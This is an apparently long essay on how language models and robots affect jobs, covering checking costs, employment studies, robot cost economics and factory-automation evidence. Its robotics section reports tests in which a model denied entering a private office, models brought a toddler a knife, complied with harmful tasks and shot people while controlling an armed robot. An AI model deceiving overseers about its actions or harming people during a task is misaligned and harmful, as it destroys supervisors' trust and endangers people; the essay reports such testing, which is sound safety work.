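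The line between work that can be checked and work that can't is blurred, partly because developers have found ways to score work that has no definite answer. They can list criteria for a good report and have another model grade each attempt against them. The score will be less reliable than a test of whether code runs, and a model may learn to raise its score without writing better reports. But some work can be checked more reliably than other work, and this changes as grading improves.

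Checking also matters after training, when a firm has to decide whether to trust the output. Suppose a worker checks every response and redoes the bad ones. If p is the share of good responses and c is the time it takes to check one, as a fraction of the time it takes to do the task, the worker spends

c + (1 − p)

of the original time. With 60% good responses and checks that take a quarter as long as the work, the worker saves 35% of the time. If p rises to 90%, the saving is 65%. But if checking a legal opinion means redoing the research, c is close to 1 and the model saves nothing, however good it is, unless the firm stops checking. Work that is hard to check may therefore stay with people for a while even after models can do it well.

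### Who answers for the decision?

A machine can't lose its licence, pay damages or go to prison, so in one sense being answerable is the part of judgement that has stayed most human. This depends on what the law and customers require, and has little to do with what machines can do.

Eloundou and colleagues score authorising repeat prescriptions as a task that a language model could speed up greatly. In its research on AI and the labour market, Anthropic reports that it has not observed its model Claude being used for this, and suggests that legal limits and the need for human checks can hold back such uses. Another possible explanation is that Claude can't access pharmacy software.

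A job isn't always safe just because someone has to be responsible for the work. A taxi driver is responsible for how the taxi is driven, but a robotaxi company can take responsibility for its cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Jobs are safer where the law requires a named professional to sign off the work, but even there one professional might sign off far more than before.

Anthropic's own workforce gives some idea of how that could go. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the AI agents that staff directed interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they have built tools to monitor the agents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) adds that employees now spend about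 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier.

In the task model this is a bottleneck, and it should make the time of people who can supervise agents more valuable. But it also weakens the idea that a human is exercising judgement, because an employee who answers for work without reading it is taking responsibility for a decision a machine made.

### Jobs exposed to language models

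If the need for judgement no longer stops machines from doing office work, employment might have fallen in the occupations most exposed to language models. Three studies of American workers look for such a fall in different ways.

Anthropic counts a task as exposed only if people already use Claude for it at work, and gives more weight to tasks Claude does on its own. It then compares the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% with no exposure. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* scores each occupation as AI progresses from chatbots to agents, then compares occupations with similar workforces between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026.

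| Study | Workers | Result in more exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All | No clear rise in unemployment |
| Anthropic | Aged 22 to 25 | 14% fall in the rate of starting new jobs, barely statistically significant |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Aged 22 to 25 | 6% to 16% fall in employment |
| *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* | All | No significant change in employment |
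| *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* | Under 30 | About 8% fewer workers for each extra 12 points of exposure |

The results for workers as a whole do not rule out modest job losses. Anthropic's method could detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point, so it would pick up a white-collar recession but could miss a slow decline. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, workers under 30 make up about a quarter of employment in exposed occupations, so an 8% fall in their employment would reduce the total in those occupations by about 2%. The study's estimate for all workers is close to that, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

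The studies agree that young people are having more trouble getting jobs than keeping them. Unemployment did not rise among young workers who had already held jobs in exposed occupations. Unemployment figures by occupation can miss people who never get a first job, because they have no previous occupation to report.

Economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and the technology industry began to shrink just as ChatGPT came out. Some economists argue that hiring in exposed occupations had weakened before then, and others blame remote work. Administrative records from the Nordic countries show little effect of AI on young workers.

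*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* tests some of these objections. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 shows no fall among young workers. Controlling for how much remote work changed in each occupation makes almost no difference, but controlling for how common it was to begin with removes up to half of the effect. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rest. The fall is 3% to 5% in comparisons that end in 2025 and about 8% in those that end in 2026, an increase one would expect if more capable AI were responsible.

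The pattern gives limited support to the idea that judgement protects workers. Most of the decline among the young came from clerical and customer service jobs, and it mainly affected those without a degree. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time positions in the same occupations. Experienced workers may have kept their jobs because they have better judgement, but firms also tend to find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. Technical occupations, where AI's abilities advanced most, contributed little to the decline. So language models can now do a great deal of nonroutine work, but the number of people employed to do it has not yet visibly fallen.

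Anthropic may be an exception. Junior staff fell from 27% of its new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese report on a study of its workforce. In an April survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement and give relatively less weight to technical expertise.

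These figures show a change in the mix of jobs more than a loss of junior ones. The junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, but Anthropic tripled in size over the past year. If technical staff grew at the same rate, the number of juniors doubled. Anthropic also sells the agents it credits with these changes. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the company's motives and framing ahead of a possible stock market listing.

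A longer-term problem is that people usually learn judgement by doing junior work. If agents write the simple code and answer the simple queries, firms that want experienced staff in ten years will have to find another way to train them.

### When judgement depends on what the robot sees

Almost all of this evidence comes from work on a screen, where somebody has already described the situation in words. A robot has to work out the situation for itself. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas points out that a chatbot can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous in any context, but a robot asked to pour hot water has to detect whether a mug or somebody's hand is underneath.

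*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well good judgement in text carries over to a robot. Five Claude models went through six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but in the simulations they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

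A model that hands over a knife because it hasn't understood that a toddler is asking has a problem with perception, which better cameras or training on images might fix. A model that suspects it entered the office but denies doing so has understood enough to tell the truth, so its failure is closer to what the argument about judgement predicts.

In other experiments, the danger was obvious from the instruction. RoboHarm, a September test by the research group Robocurve, used real robot arms controlled by GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, a model built for robots. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) describes tasks such as stabbing a baby doll and mixing hazardous chemicals. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials. Twenty of those refusals came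 from one model on one task. If the trials were spread evenly, that model refused the task every time, so it could apply its judgement to a robot arm but did so for only one kind of danger. Some of the compliance is less alarming than it sounds, since stabbing a doll hurts nobody.

The differences between models suggest that training matters a great deal. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), five models controlled a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs. Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker in 20 of 30 runs, though some people would defend using force in that case. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. If judgement in physical situations were beyond machines of this type, all five should have struggled.

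The simulations show that a model's good answers to written questions are poor evidence that it can safely look after someone. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the results don't show how often a robot in a real nursery would make such mistakes. The simulations also don't compare the models with tired or badly trained human carers, or show that the failures will last.

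There are other reasons for caution in care. Carers know personal details about the people they look after, and Lindahl (2025) reports research in which robots controlled by popular language models failed safety and discrimination tests when they had access to such information. Supervisors also need a truthful account of each shift. If a robot sometimes gives false answers about where it has been, the care home will need recordings and movement logs instead.

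*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where robots carry meals, water and laundry while staff spend their time with the residents. The task-based account would divide the job the same way, leaving the fetching to machines and the caring to people. But fetching can also require judgement, such as knowing not to bring a knife to a toddler. Carrying a glass of water to a resident is simple unless the resident has trouble swallowing, which a carer notices without treating it as a separate task. A care home could avoid some of these problems by letting robots carry only a short list of safe items to rooms that staff have approved. The robot would then need much less judgement, because staff would have made the decisions in advance.

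## If a robot can do a task, when does it get the task?

Under the cost rule, a robot that can do a task gets it only if it is also cheaper than a person. Anthropic estimates that robots can currently do 34% of American work, measured by hours, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3%, so people are still cheaper for about 99% of the work that robots can do. Some of the reasons are unrelated to touch, but a poor sense of touch also makes robots more expensive to use, because it makes them work slowly, drop things and need help from people.

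### How Anthropic compared the costs

According to *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese article on the study, the researchers estimated the yearly cost of using robots to produce as much as one person. They included the cost of buying and installing the machines, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. For example, if a firm needed two robots at $25,000 a year each to match one packer, the comparison would be between $50,000 and the cost of employing the packer.

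The researchers estimated these costs using Claude, Anthropic's own model, and nobody measured them in workplaces. The 0.3% figure is sensitive to errors in the costs. If robots were 20% cheaper, the researchers estimate, they would be competitive for 0.8% of working hours. A fairly small overestimate of robot costs could therefore leave out more than half of the competitive work, although 0.8% is still far below 34%.

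If the cost rule holds, the figure should be small. When a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, firms tend to buy it, and people stop doing the task. Anthropic's percentages are shares of the hours that people still work. The 0.3% is therefore closer to a measure of the work that firms could already save money by automating, but haven't yet, than of how much work machines have taken over.

### Packers and welders

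최 names packing as a kind of work in which robots are cost-competitive, but this can't be true of all packing. The 659,600 hand packers of 2022 were about 0.4% of American workers, so their hours alone would exceed the 0.3%. Robots are probably cheaper for only some packing, as in the warehouse example, where robots sort boxes and people handle soft goods.

Robots are much further from being competitive at welding. A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished work. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing people. 中村 explains that lining up heavy parts and reaching awkward places require separate equipment.

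The fivefold figure is the cost of replacing a welder, not the cost of welding alone. A firm can buy a robot for the welds and leave the ladders to a person, as long as neither spends too much time waiting for the other. Cost estimates for the whole job may therefore leave out some cheaper ways to automate part of it.

### Forty years to reach 10%

Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. Anthropic calculates that if this continues, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

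A 3% yearly fall cuts prices by about 70% over 40 years. If the whole cost of using a robot falls at that rate, we can also use the projection to estimate roughly how expensive robots are now. If a robot only becomes competitive at a task in the fortieth year, it must cost about 3.4 times as much as a person today. The same reasoning, applied to the estimate for a 20% price cut, gives the following breakdown.

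| Robot's cost today, compared with a person's | Share of US working hours |
|---|---|
| Lower | 0.3% |
| Up to 1.25 times | 0.5% |
| 1.25 to 3.4 times | 9.2% |
| More than 3.4 times | 24% |

For most of the work they can do, robots therefore cost more than three times the price at which they would be competitive. The breakdown also implies that automation would speed up even if prices kept falling at the same rate. Prices would take about seven years to fall by 20%, and in that time the competitive share would grow by about 0.07 percentage points a year. Over the following 33 years it would grow by an average of 0.28 points a year.

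Anthropic also calculated what would happen if robots improved faster. 中村 points out that these calculations hold wages and the content of jobs fixed, so they do not forecast how quickly firms will adopt robots.

### When would a robot pack the soft goods?

In the warehouse, packing soft goods costs $60 per human-equivalent hour by robot and $20 by hand. If the robot's cost falls by a fraction g each year and wages stay the same, the number of years until the two are equal is

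t = ln(robot's cost / worker's cost) / −ln(1 − g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% a year, t is ln(3) / 0.0305, or about 36 years.

If better touch doubles the robot's packing speed from 0.2 to 0.4 of a worker's for the same hourly rent, its cost per human-equivalent hour falls to $30 and the wait shortens to about 13 years. The table shows the wait for other speeds and rates of price decline.

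| Yearly fall in robot costs | Speed 0.2 ($60) | Speed 0.4 ($30) | Speed 0.5 ($24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 36 years | 13 years | 6 years |
| 5% | 21 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 20% | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |

At a speed of 0.6, the robot would match the worker's cost immediately. Doubling the speed from 0.2 to 0.4 brings that date forward by 23 years if prices fall slowly, but by only about three if they fall by 20% a year. So how much touch affects the date depends on how fast robots get cheaper for other reasons.

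After its price has fallen 3% a year for 20 years, the robot still costs about $33, against $20 for the worker, so people still pack the soft goods in this warehouse. A visitor might wrongly conclude that the work needs a human hand, when the robot could have done it all along.

Wages won't stay the same, either. If they rose by 1% a year after inflation, the robot would become competitive after about 27 years instead of 36. But cheaper robots can also hold wages down, which delays automation. Adachi, an economist who used the prices of imported robots to estimate robot costs by occupation, found that a 10% fall in those costs was associated with 1.2% lower wages in American production and transport jobs. If packers' wages responded in the same way and didn't otherwise grow, the robot would become competitive after about 41 years. This estimate extends a past association over a much longer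 period, so it only illustrates the direction of the effect.

### What a poor sense of touch costs

Speed is only part of the cost of poor touch. A robot that handles things badly also makes mistakes, and somebody has to correct them. Suppose a worker on $20 an hour packs 100 items, at 20 cents each, and a robot can pack them for 15 cents each. Every time the robot fails, a person spends three minutes sorting out the problem, which costs $1. If p is the robot's success rate, its true cost per item in cents is

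15 + 100 × (1 − p)

At a 99% success rate, the robot costs 16 cents, which is less than the worker. At 95% it costs the same as the worker, and at 90% it costs 25 cents, before the firm pays for anything the robot broke. A robot with a high success rate can therefore still be too expensive. A finger sensor could reduce the failures, but so could grippier fingers or a stiffer bag, and the firm has reason to choose whichever is cheapest.

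Supervision is human work, so it doesn't get cheaper when machines do. Suppose $2 of the robot's $12 hourly rent pays for a person on $20 an hour who watches ten robots. At a fifth of a worker's speed, the robot needs five hours to do an hour's packing, so supervision accounts for $10 of the $60. To match the packer's $20, the other $50 would have to fall to $10, which takes 53 years at 3% a year. If the person could watch only five robots, supervision alone would cost as much as the packer, and cheaper machines alone could never make the robot less expensive than the packer.

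Better sensing can help here too. A robot that detects its gripper is empty can try again by itself, so one person can look after more robots.

### An earlier estimate, for cameras

In work that involves no handling, too, machines can do some tasks that it does not pay to automate. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated which visual tasks American firms would save money by giving to computer vision, software that interprets images. The tasks included checking products for defects and looking for anomalies in medical scans.

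They identified 414 such tasks in American businesses outside farming. They asked people familiar with each job how accurate a system would have to be and what it would cost to collect examples for training. They added up the costs of engineering, data and computing over a system's five-year life and compared the total with the wages that firms pay for the task. The tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of those wages.

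One paper gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of a baker's work, so a camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. Much of the expense comes from making the system accurate. In the paper's equation, halving the error rate takes more than 300 times as much training data.

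Svanberg and colleagues define a system's "minimum viable scale" as the amount of work at which it breaks even. For example, if a system for checking ingredients cost $100,000 a year, seven such bakeries would have to share it. They therefore expected automation to spread faster if suppliers sold computer vision as a service to many firms, or if its costs fell quickly.

Suppliers now sell it that way. A bakery can send a photograph to a general-purpose model and ask whether the flour looks spoiled, without collecting thousands of pictures or training a model. The 23% estimate is therefore probably too low for 2026, at least for tasks where such a model is accurate enough. The bakery still has to install a camera, connect it to the model, decide what to do when the model is wrong, and have someone throw out the spoiled flour.

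Anthropic estimates that robots are competitive for about 1% of the work they can do, compared with 23% for computer vision in 2024. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but 中村 gives a good reason to expect a gap. A company can copy software and distribute it widely, but it has to build, install and maintain each robot separately.

### Installation, downtime and small orders

Besides buying a robot, a firm has to pay to integrate it into the workplace. Engineers choose a gripper, program the movements, connect the robot to the firm's software and make the area safe. In a warehouse, they may also have to move shelves or add a conveyor, and the firm may lose orders while they work.

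Suppose the robot that sorts boxes costs $100,000 to integrate and saves $5 for each hour of human work it replaces. The warehouse must replace 20,000 hours of work to recover the money. That takes about a year if the robot replaces ten full-time sorters, but ten years if it replaces one, and the robot may wear out first. If the products change every few months and each change requires new programming, a small firm may never break even.

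A firm's size therefore affects which of its tasks need touch in practice. A large warehouse can afford to redesign its packaging for a simple gripper, while a small one keeps a person who can pick up anything. If two firms do the same work and only the larger one uses robots, the robots' sense of touch can't fully explain the difference.

Downtime adds to the cost, especially when machines depend on each other. If a line has ten machines that each work 98% of the time, and any failure stops all of them, the line runs only about 82% of the time. A person can often work around a jammed conveyor or a missing label.

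Some robots need less integration than others. *Collaborative Robots in the Workplace* (Jacobs) describes robots designed to work directly with people, whereas traditional industrial systems keep people away. Firms can install collaborative robots themselves at low cost, which makes automation more practical for a small workshop. The robot does part of the work, though, and a person beside it does the rest.

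### Does a robot cost $2 an hour or $40?

Published estimates of what a robot costs to run differ by a factor of 20, mainly because they count different things. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026), an article written with the venture capitalist Navin Chaddha, compares several of them.

The consultancy Roland Berger estimates that running a humanoid robot costs $2 an hour. This covers energy, software, network connections and scheduled maintenance, but excludes the price of the robot. The investment bank JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12 an hour, and that matching one worker takes about two humanoids, which brings the cost of an hour of one worker's output to about $20 to $24. Reports on early industrial use give a cost of more than $35 an hour when robots stand idle for much of the day and people supervise them closely.

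Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, published its own cost figures in a filing ahead of a merger. Its next robot would cost about $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year. That is $40 an hour if the robot runs for one shift (2,000 hours a year) and $20 an hour if it runs for two. Agility compares this with a worker who costs $30 an hour in total, so the robot becomes cheaper at about 2,700 hours a year.

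This calculation treats an hour of the robot's work as equal to an hour of a person's. If a firm needed two robots per worker, as JPMorgan estimates for humanoids in general, each would have to work more than 5,300 hours a year, or nearly 15 hours every day.

Agility's figures are projections for a product it wants to sell, in a document that investors will read, but they are more useful than the $2 estimate because they include the cost of the machine. Agility's record so far is short. Its Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customers' sites, about as much as 32 full-time employees work in a year. In 2025 the company had net sales of $1.78 million and an operating loss of $140.2 million.

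Minevich mainly argues that the hours a robot works can matter more than its price. A $90,000 robot that lasts five years costs $9 an hour if it works 2,000 hours a year, and $18 if it works 1,000. With another $3 an hour for maintenance and other expenses, the busier robot costs $12, as in the warehouse example. Below about 1,400 hours a year, the robot's hourly cost would exceed $16, and people would sort boxes more cheaply. A warehouse that is busy mainly before Christmas might therefore keep its sorters, even though a robot could do the job well.

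### Would general-purpose robots break the price trend?

The 40-year projection assumes that robots will keep getting cheaper at the same rate as in the past. Some people expect general-purpose robots, which could do many kinds of work with the same body, to get cheaper much faster. *Why should we think about robots doing tasks instead of jobs?*, by RethinkX, a think tank that predicts rapid technological disruption, argues that a software update can give a robot new skills and that firms can use one robot in many roles.

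If that works, it would reduce two of the largest costs. A new task would need less engineering, and a robot that had finished sorting could move to another job instead of standing idle. Software can also make a robot faster without changing its price. In the warehouse, an update that doubled packing speed would lower costs as much as 23 years of 3% annual price falls.

Mass production could also lower the cost of robots. For many manufactured goods, the cost falls by a fairly steady percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If that percentage were 20% for humanoids, the total would have to reach about 30 times its current level to cut the cost by two-thirds. That could take five years if the total doubled every year, but 34 if it doubled every seven years. Humanoid makers have built few robots so far, so early doublings should be easier than they are for industrial arms.

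RethinkX's *Aren't there uniquely human jobs that no machine could ever do?* goes further, describing humanoids as "already approaching cost parity with human labor across much of the global economy". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 0.3%, especially since wages in most countries are lower than in the United States. Where workers earn $3 an hour, a robot that costs $12 an hour has to do the work of four people to match the cost of their labor.

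The case for robot costs falling faster than the 3% trend also depends on whether robots can apply what they have learned to new tasks and places. Minevich calls a robot that needs an engineer whenever its surroundings change "an ongoing integration project". A humanoid like that has a general-purpose body, but the firm still pays for each new task separately. For now, robots' difficulty with new objects and places is a good reason to doubt that their costs will fall as fast as RethinkX expects. The 3% trend is not a safe forecast either, because it comes from a period when robots seldom learned new jobs from software updates.

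### Rules, accidents and customers

Even a cheaper robot may not get the task. Anthropic lists regulation and people's preferences as further barriers, along with what robots can do.

A ban keeps a robot out whatever it costs, but many rules only make the robot more expensive to use. If the law required one person to watch each robot, the warehouse would pay $32 an hour for the pair, and it would be cheaper to have the person sort the boxes. If one person could watch 20 robots, the rule would add only $1 an hour to the cost of each. Regulators could therefore change which tasks go to robots by changing the number of robots one person may watch, even if the technology stayed the same.

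Liability also adds to the cost of a robot. Suppose a robot that moves among people injures someone once in every 100,000 hours, and each injury costs the firm $500,000. That adds $5 for each hour the robot runs. The warehouse robot's advantage in sorting is only $4 an hour, so the added cost would stop it from taking over that task. A fenced robot avoids most of this cost but needs more space. Employers pay for workers' injuries too, so a robot that lifts heavy loads may save money on accidents overall.

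Customers may also pay more to be served by a person. If diners would pay $3 less for a meal that a robot served, the restaurant should count that $3 as part of the robot's cost. People who order a jumper online don't see who packed it, so this preference hardly protects packers. It could protect waiters and carers, even in tasks that need little touch or judgement, such as bringing a cup of tea. Some customers would prefer the machine, for example to avoid making conversation in a taxi.

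## What have robots done to jobs and wages so far?

Industrial robots took over factory work in the United States and Germany, but total employment fell only in the American areas most exposed to them. Most of the evidence comes from the 1990s and 2000s, when robots were mainly scripted arms in car, electronics, plastics and metal factories. It is good evidence about routine factory work, but much weaker about work that needs touch or judgement.

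### How economists isolate the effect of robots

If a town's factories buy robots and the town then loses jobs, something other than the robots may have caused the losses. A struggling company might buy robots to survive, or cheap imports might ruin it at the same time. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) tried to rule out such explanations by comparing 722 local labour markets across the mainland United States.

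No survey counts the robots in each area, so they predicted the number from the industries an area already had:

exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

Suppose car makers add 10 robots per thousand workers. A town with 20% of its jobs in car making then has an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers, and a town with 2% has an exposure of 0.2. If robots reduce employment, the first town should do worse than the second.

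Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the growth in robots using figures from Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. A strike or a fall in sales at American car makers might change how many robots they buy, but it would hardly affect how many Danish or Italian factories buy. If an industry adopts robots in all these countries, it is probably because robots have become better at its work.

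The method fails if something else harmed the same industries on both sides of the Atlantic. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the industries adopting robots were not the ones facing the most competition from China. Areas that robots would later affect had also done no worse than others between 1970 and 1990. Car making still accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in exposure to robots, so the comparison is largely between car towns and other places. But robots in other industries had a similar estimated effect.

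### Fewer jobs in exposed American areas

Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, compared with other areas. The fall in employment was equivalent to about six jobs per robot. In the example above, the employment rate in the car town would fall by about 0.7 percentage points relative to the other town.

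Comparing areas misses any benefit that they all share, such as cheaper cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated this benefit using a model of trade between areas. Including it reduced their estimate of the national loss to about 3.3 jobs per robot and 0.42% of wages for each extra robot per thousand workers. They advise more caution about the national figures because these depend on the model's assumptions.

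The United States gained about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, so the national estimate implies a loss of about 400,000 jobs. American manufacturing employment fell by about 8 million between 1979 and 2010, according to *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026). The periods differ, but robots can explain only a small part of that decline.

### Why total employment held up in Germany

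Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same method to 402 German regions from 1994 to 2014. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, but the exposed regions lost no jobs overall. The table shows the estimated effect of one more robot on jobs in the same area.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2 to 3 fewer | 1.7 fewer |
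| Other work | 3 to 4 fewer | 2 more |
| Total | About 6 fewer | No clear change |

The effects of robots in the two countries differ mainly outside the factories. In American areas exposed to robots, jobs also disappeared in construction, shops and personal services, probably because people who had lost factory wages spent less locally. In Germany, the new jobs were mostly in business services, which include computing, cleaning and security. The factories evidently bought more from local suppliers.

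*Automation*, Restrepo's (2023) review of this research, suggests that robots raised productivity more in Germany and that more of the gain stayed in the exposed regions. Some of those regions may have gained work making and installing robots. Dauth and colleagues also point to labour protections, because manufacturing losses were concentrated in regions with weaker unions.

The German estimates are less certain than the table may suggest. By the researchers' more cautious measure of statistical error, neither the loss of manufacturing jobs nor the gain in other jobs is clearly different from zero. The finding that total employment did not fall much is more certain than the estimate of how many jobs moved between sectors.

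In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, but they did reduce low-skilled workers' share of it.

"Not significantly" is compatible with a large effect here. Restrepo reports that the study's appendix estimates a substantial fall in employment in the industries with the most robots, but too imprecisely to rule out no change. Comparing industries also misses some of the losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo found. If laid-off car workers stop eating out, the resulting job losses are in restaurants, not in the car industry.

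### Why companies that buy robots grow

Studies of individual companies seem to contradict the American result. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) studied 55,390 French firms. Only 598 of them adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms had 20% of manufacturing employment. Hours worked at the adopters rose by 10.9%, according to MIT News. Restrepo's review describes similar employment growth, of about 10%, at Spanish and Danish manufacturers that adopted robots.

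This growth came at the expense of competitors. Suppose ten furniture makers employ 100 people each, and one of them buys robots. It cuts its prices, wins customers and grows to 110 workers, while each of the other nine shrinks to 97. The industry now employs 983 people instead of 1,000, yet in a comparison of the ten firms, robots would be associated with job growth. In France, a 20-percentage-point rise in an industry's use of robots coincided with a 3.2% fall in its employment.

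Companies may also buy robots because they are already growing, which would make the effect of robots on employment look better than it is. So even if a manager is right that robots created jobs at the company, the same may not be true of the industry.

### What happened to the workers themselves

An average for a region or a company can hide large differences between people. Dauth and colleagues followed individual German workers and found that robots hardly changed their average earnings. Workers who stayed at the same plant usually moved to new tasks and earned more, but those who had to leave lost significant earnings and did not easily recover.

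Workers exposed to robots were more likely than others to stay with their original employer. German companies adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people, and those they didn't hire started their careers in services instead. A study of layoffs alone would therefore have missed most of the displacement.

Restrepo describes two studies in which workers did worse. In the Netherlands, people whose employers made a large investment in automation lost about 10% of a year's income over the next five years. In the United States, telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940. When a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Existing operators became less likely to have a job at all, and those who found other work generally earned less. Women who entered the labour market later were as likely to have jobs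 as before, though some may have had worse-paid ones.

### What the factory record shows about touch and judgement

American job losses were largest among machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials. In German manufacturing, each robot was associated with about 2.3 fewer jobs in the most routine occupations and a small, statistically uncertain gain in other occupations. Both results match what Autor, Levy and Murnane predicted about routine manual work.

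These studies are a poor test of whether touch or judgement protects workers, because the robots in them could do little except routine work. The robot industry calls them "fully autonomous" in its statistics only because they run without an operator. If scripted robots did not take over nonroutine work, we can infer little from that about whether better robots could.

Sewing limp fabric is a standard example of work that needs touch, which may be why American textile and clothing factories added few robots. Their employment still fell steeply, which Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute mostly to imports and to companies moving production abroad.

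Food manufacturing fits the argument less well. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* lists food processing among the industries where the need for touch has held back automation, but Acemoglu and Restrepo count food and drink among the heavily robotised industries. Both could be right if robots stack boxes while people trim meat. Robot statistics cover whole industries, so they can't show which tasks the robots do.

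Machine tools provide some evidence that machines can replace manual skill without a sense of touch. Restrepo describes a study of computer-controlled lathes and milling machines, which spread through American metalworking from the 1970s. They took over work from semi-skilled operators, who had guided the cutting by hand. The machine clamps the metal in a known position and follows a programmed path, so it has much less need for touch. Areas exposed to these machines lost metalworking jobs, but other local manufacturers hired enough people to offset the loss.

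### Workers' tasks after robots arrive

If machines take the routine tasks, the people who keep their jobs should be left with more interesting work. Nikolova, Lepinteur and Cnossen (2023), in *Just Another Cog in the Machine?*, tested this with surveys of 16,862 workers in 20 European countries in 2010 and 2015. Instead of inferring tasks from job titles, they used workers' own answers about what they did all day. They combined the answers into four scores:

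- **Physical:** carrying heavy loads and working in tiring or painful positions.
- **Routine:** repetitive movements, monotonous tasks, a pace set by a machine, and little choice over the order or speed of work.
- **Abstract:** solving unforeseen problems, doing complex tasks and learning new things.
- **Social:** dealing with customers, patients or pupils, and supervising others.

They then compared workers in industries that had added different numbers of robots. As in the American study, they used robot adoption in the same industries in other countries to isolate the effect of robots.

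Work became less physically demanding where robots arrived, but it also became more routine. Doubling the growth in robots raised the routine score by about 6%, and lowered the abstract score by 5% and the social score by 7%. Nikolova and colleagues call this the "Polanyi effect". A robot takes over most of a process, and a person works at the robot's pace on the small parts it can't do.

In these industries, the workers who remained reported less problem-solving than before, which does not fit well with the claim that machines leave judgement to people. The claim about touch fits better, because repetitive hand and arm movements, among other things, increased. In a warehouse where Kiva's robots bring the shelves, for example, the remaining work requires a human hand but little judgement.

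Dauth and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that German workers moved into occupations with more abstract tasks, but the two studies measure different things. The German study assigns each occupation the tasks it typically involved in 1991, so it detects a move from machine operator to technician but not a change in what operators do. The European survey detects changes within an occupation, but it sampled different people each time, so it can't follow anyone from one job to another. Some workers may have moved to better jobs while the jobs of those who stayed got duller.

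### Human work that pays badly

Cleaning, cooking, caring and building still employ large numbers of manual workers, and robots have done little of this work. Nikolova and colleagues left most service industries out of their analysis because these industries, which employed about 63% of the people in the survey, hardly use industrial robots.

Autor and Dorn's *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013) covers the period from 1980 to 2005. Areas that had specialised in routine work adopted more computers, and their less-educated workers moved into service jobs. Pay grew faster at the top and bottom than in the middle. They attribute this to computers, which made routine work cheap but could not provide the meals, haircuts and care that people still wanted.

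Service pay therefore rose relative to pay in middle-wage jobs, but it stayed low. As in the warehouse example, the cost of a machine sets only an upper limit on pay. Below that limit, pay depends on how many people can do the task and how much customers want it. Almost everyone has a good sense of touch, so a job that requires no rarer ability will have many applicants, however hard it is for a robot.

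Displaced workers add to the number of applicants for jobs that need little training. An assembler who loses a factory job can start cleaning offices fairly quickly, but can't become a dentist. Former telephone operators had the same problem. In the American robot study, wages fell mostly in the lower and middle parts of the pay scale, but among workers without a degree the losses extended almost to the top of the scale.

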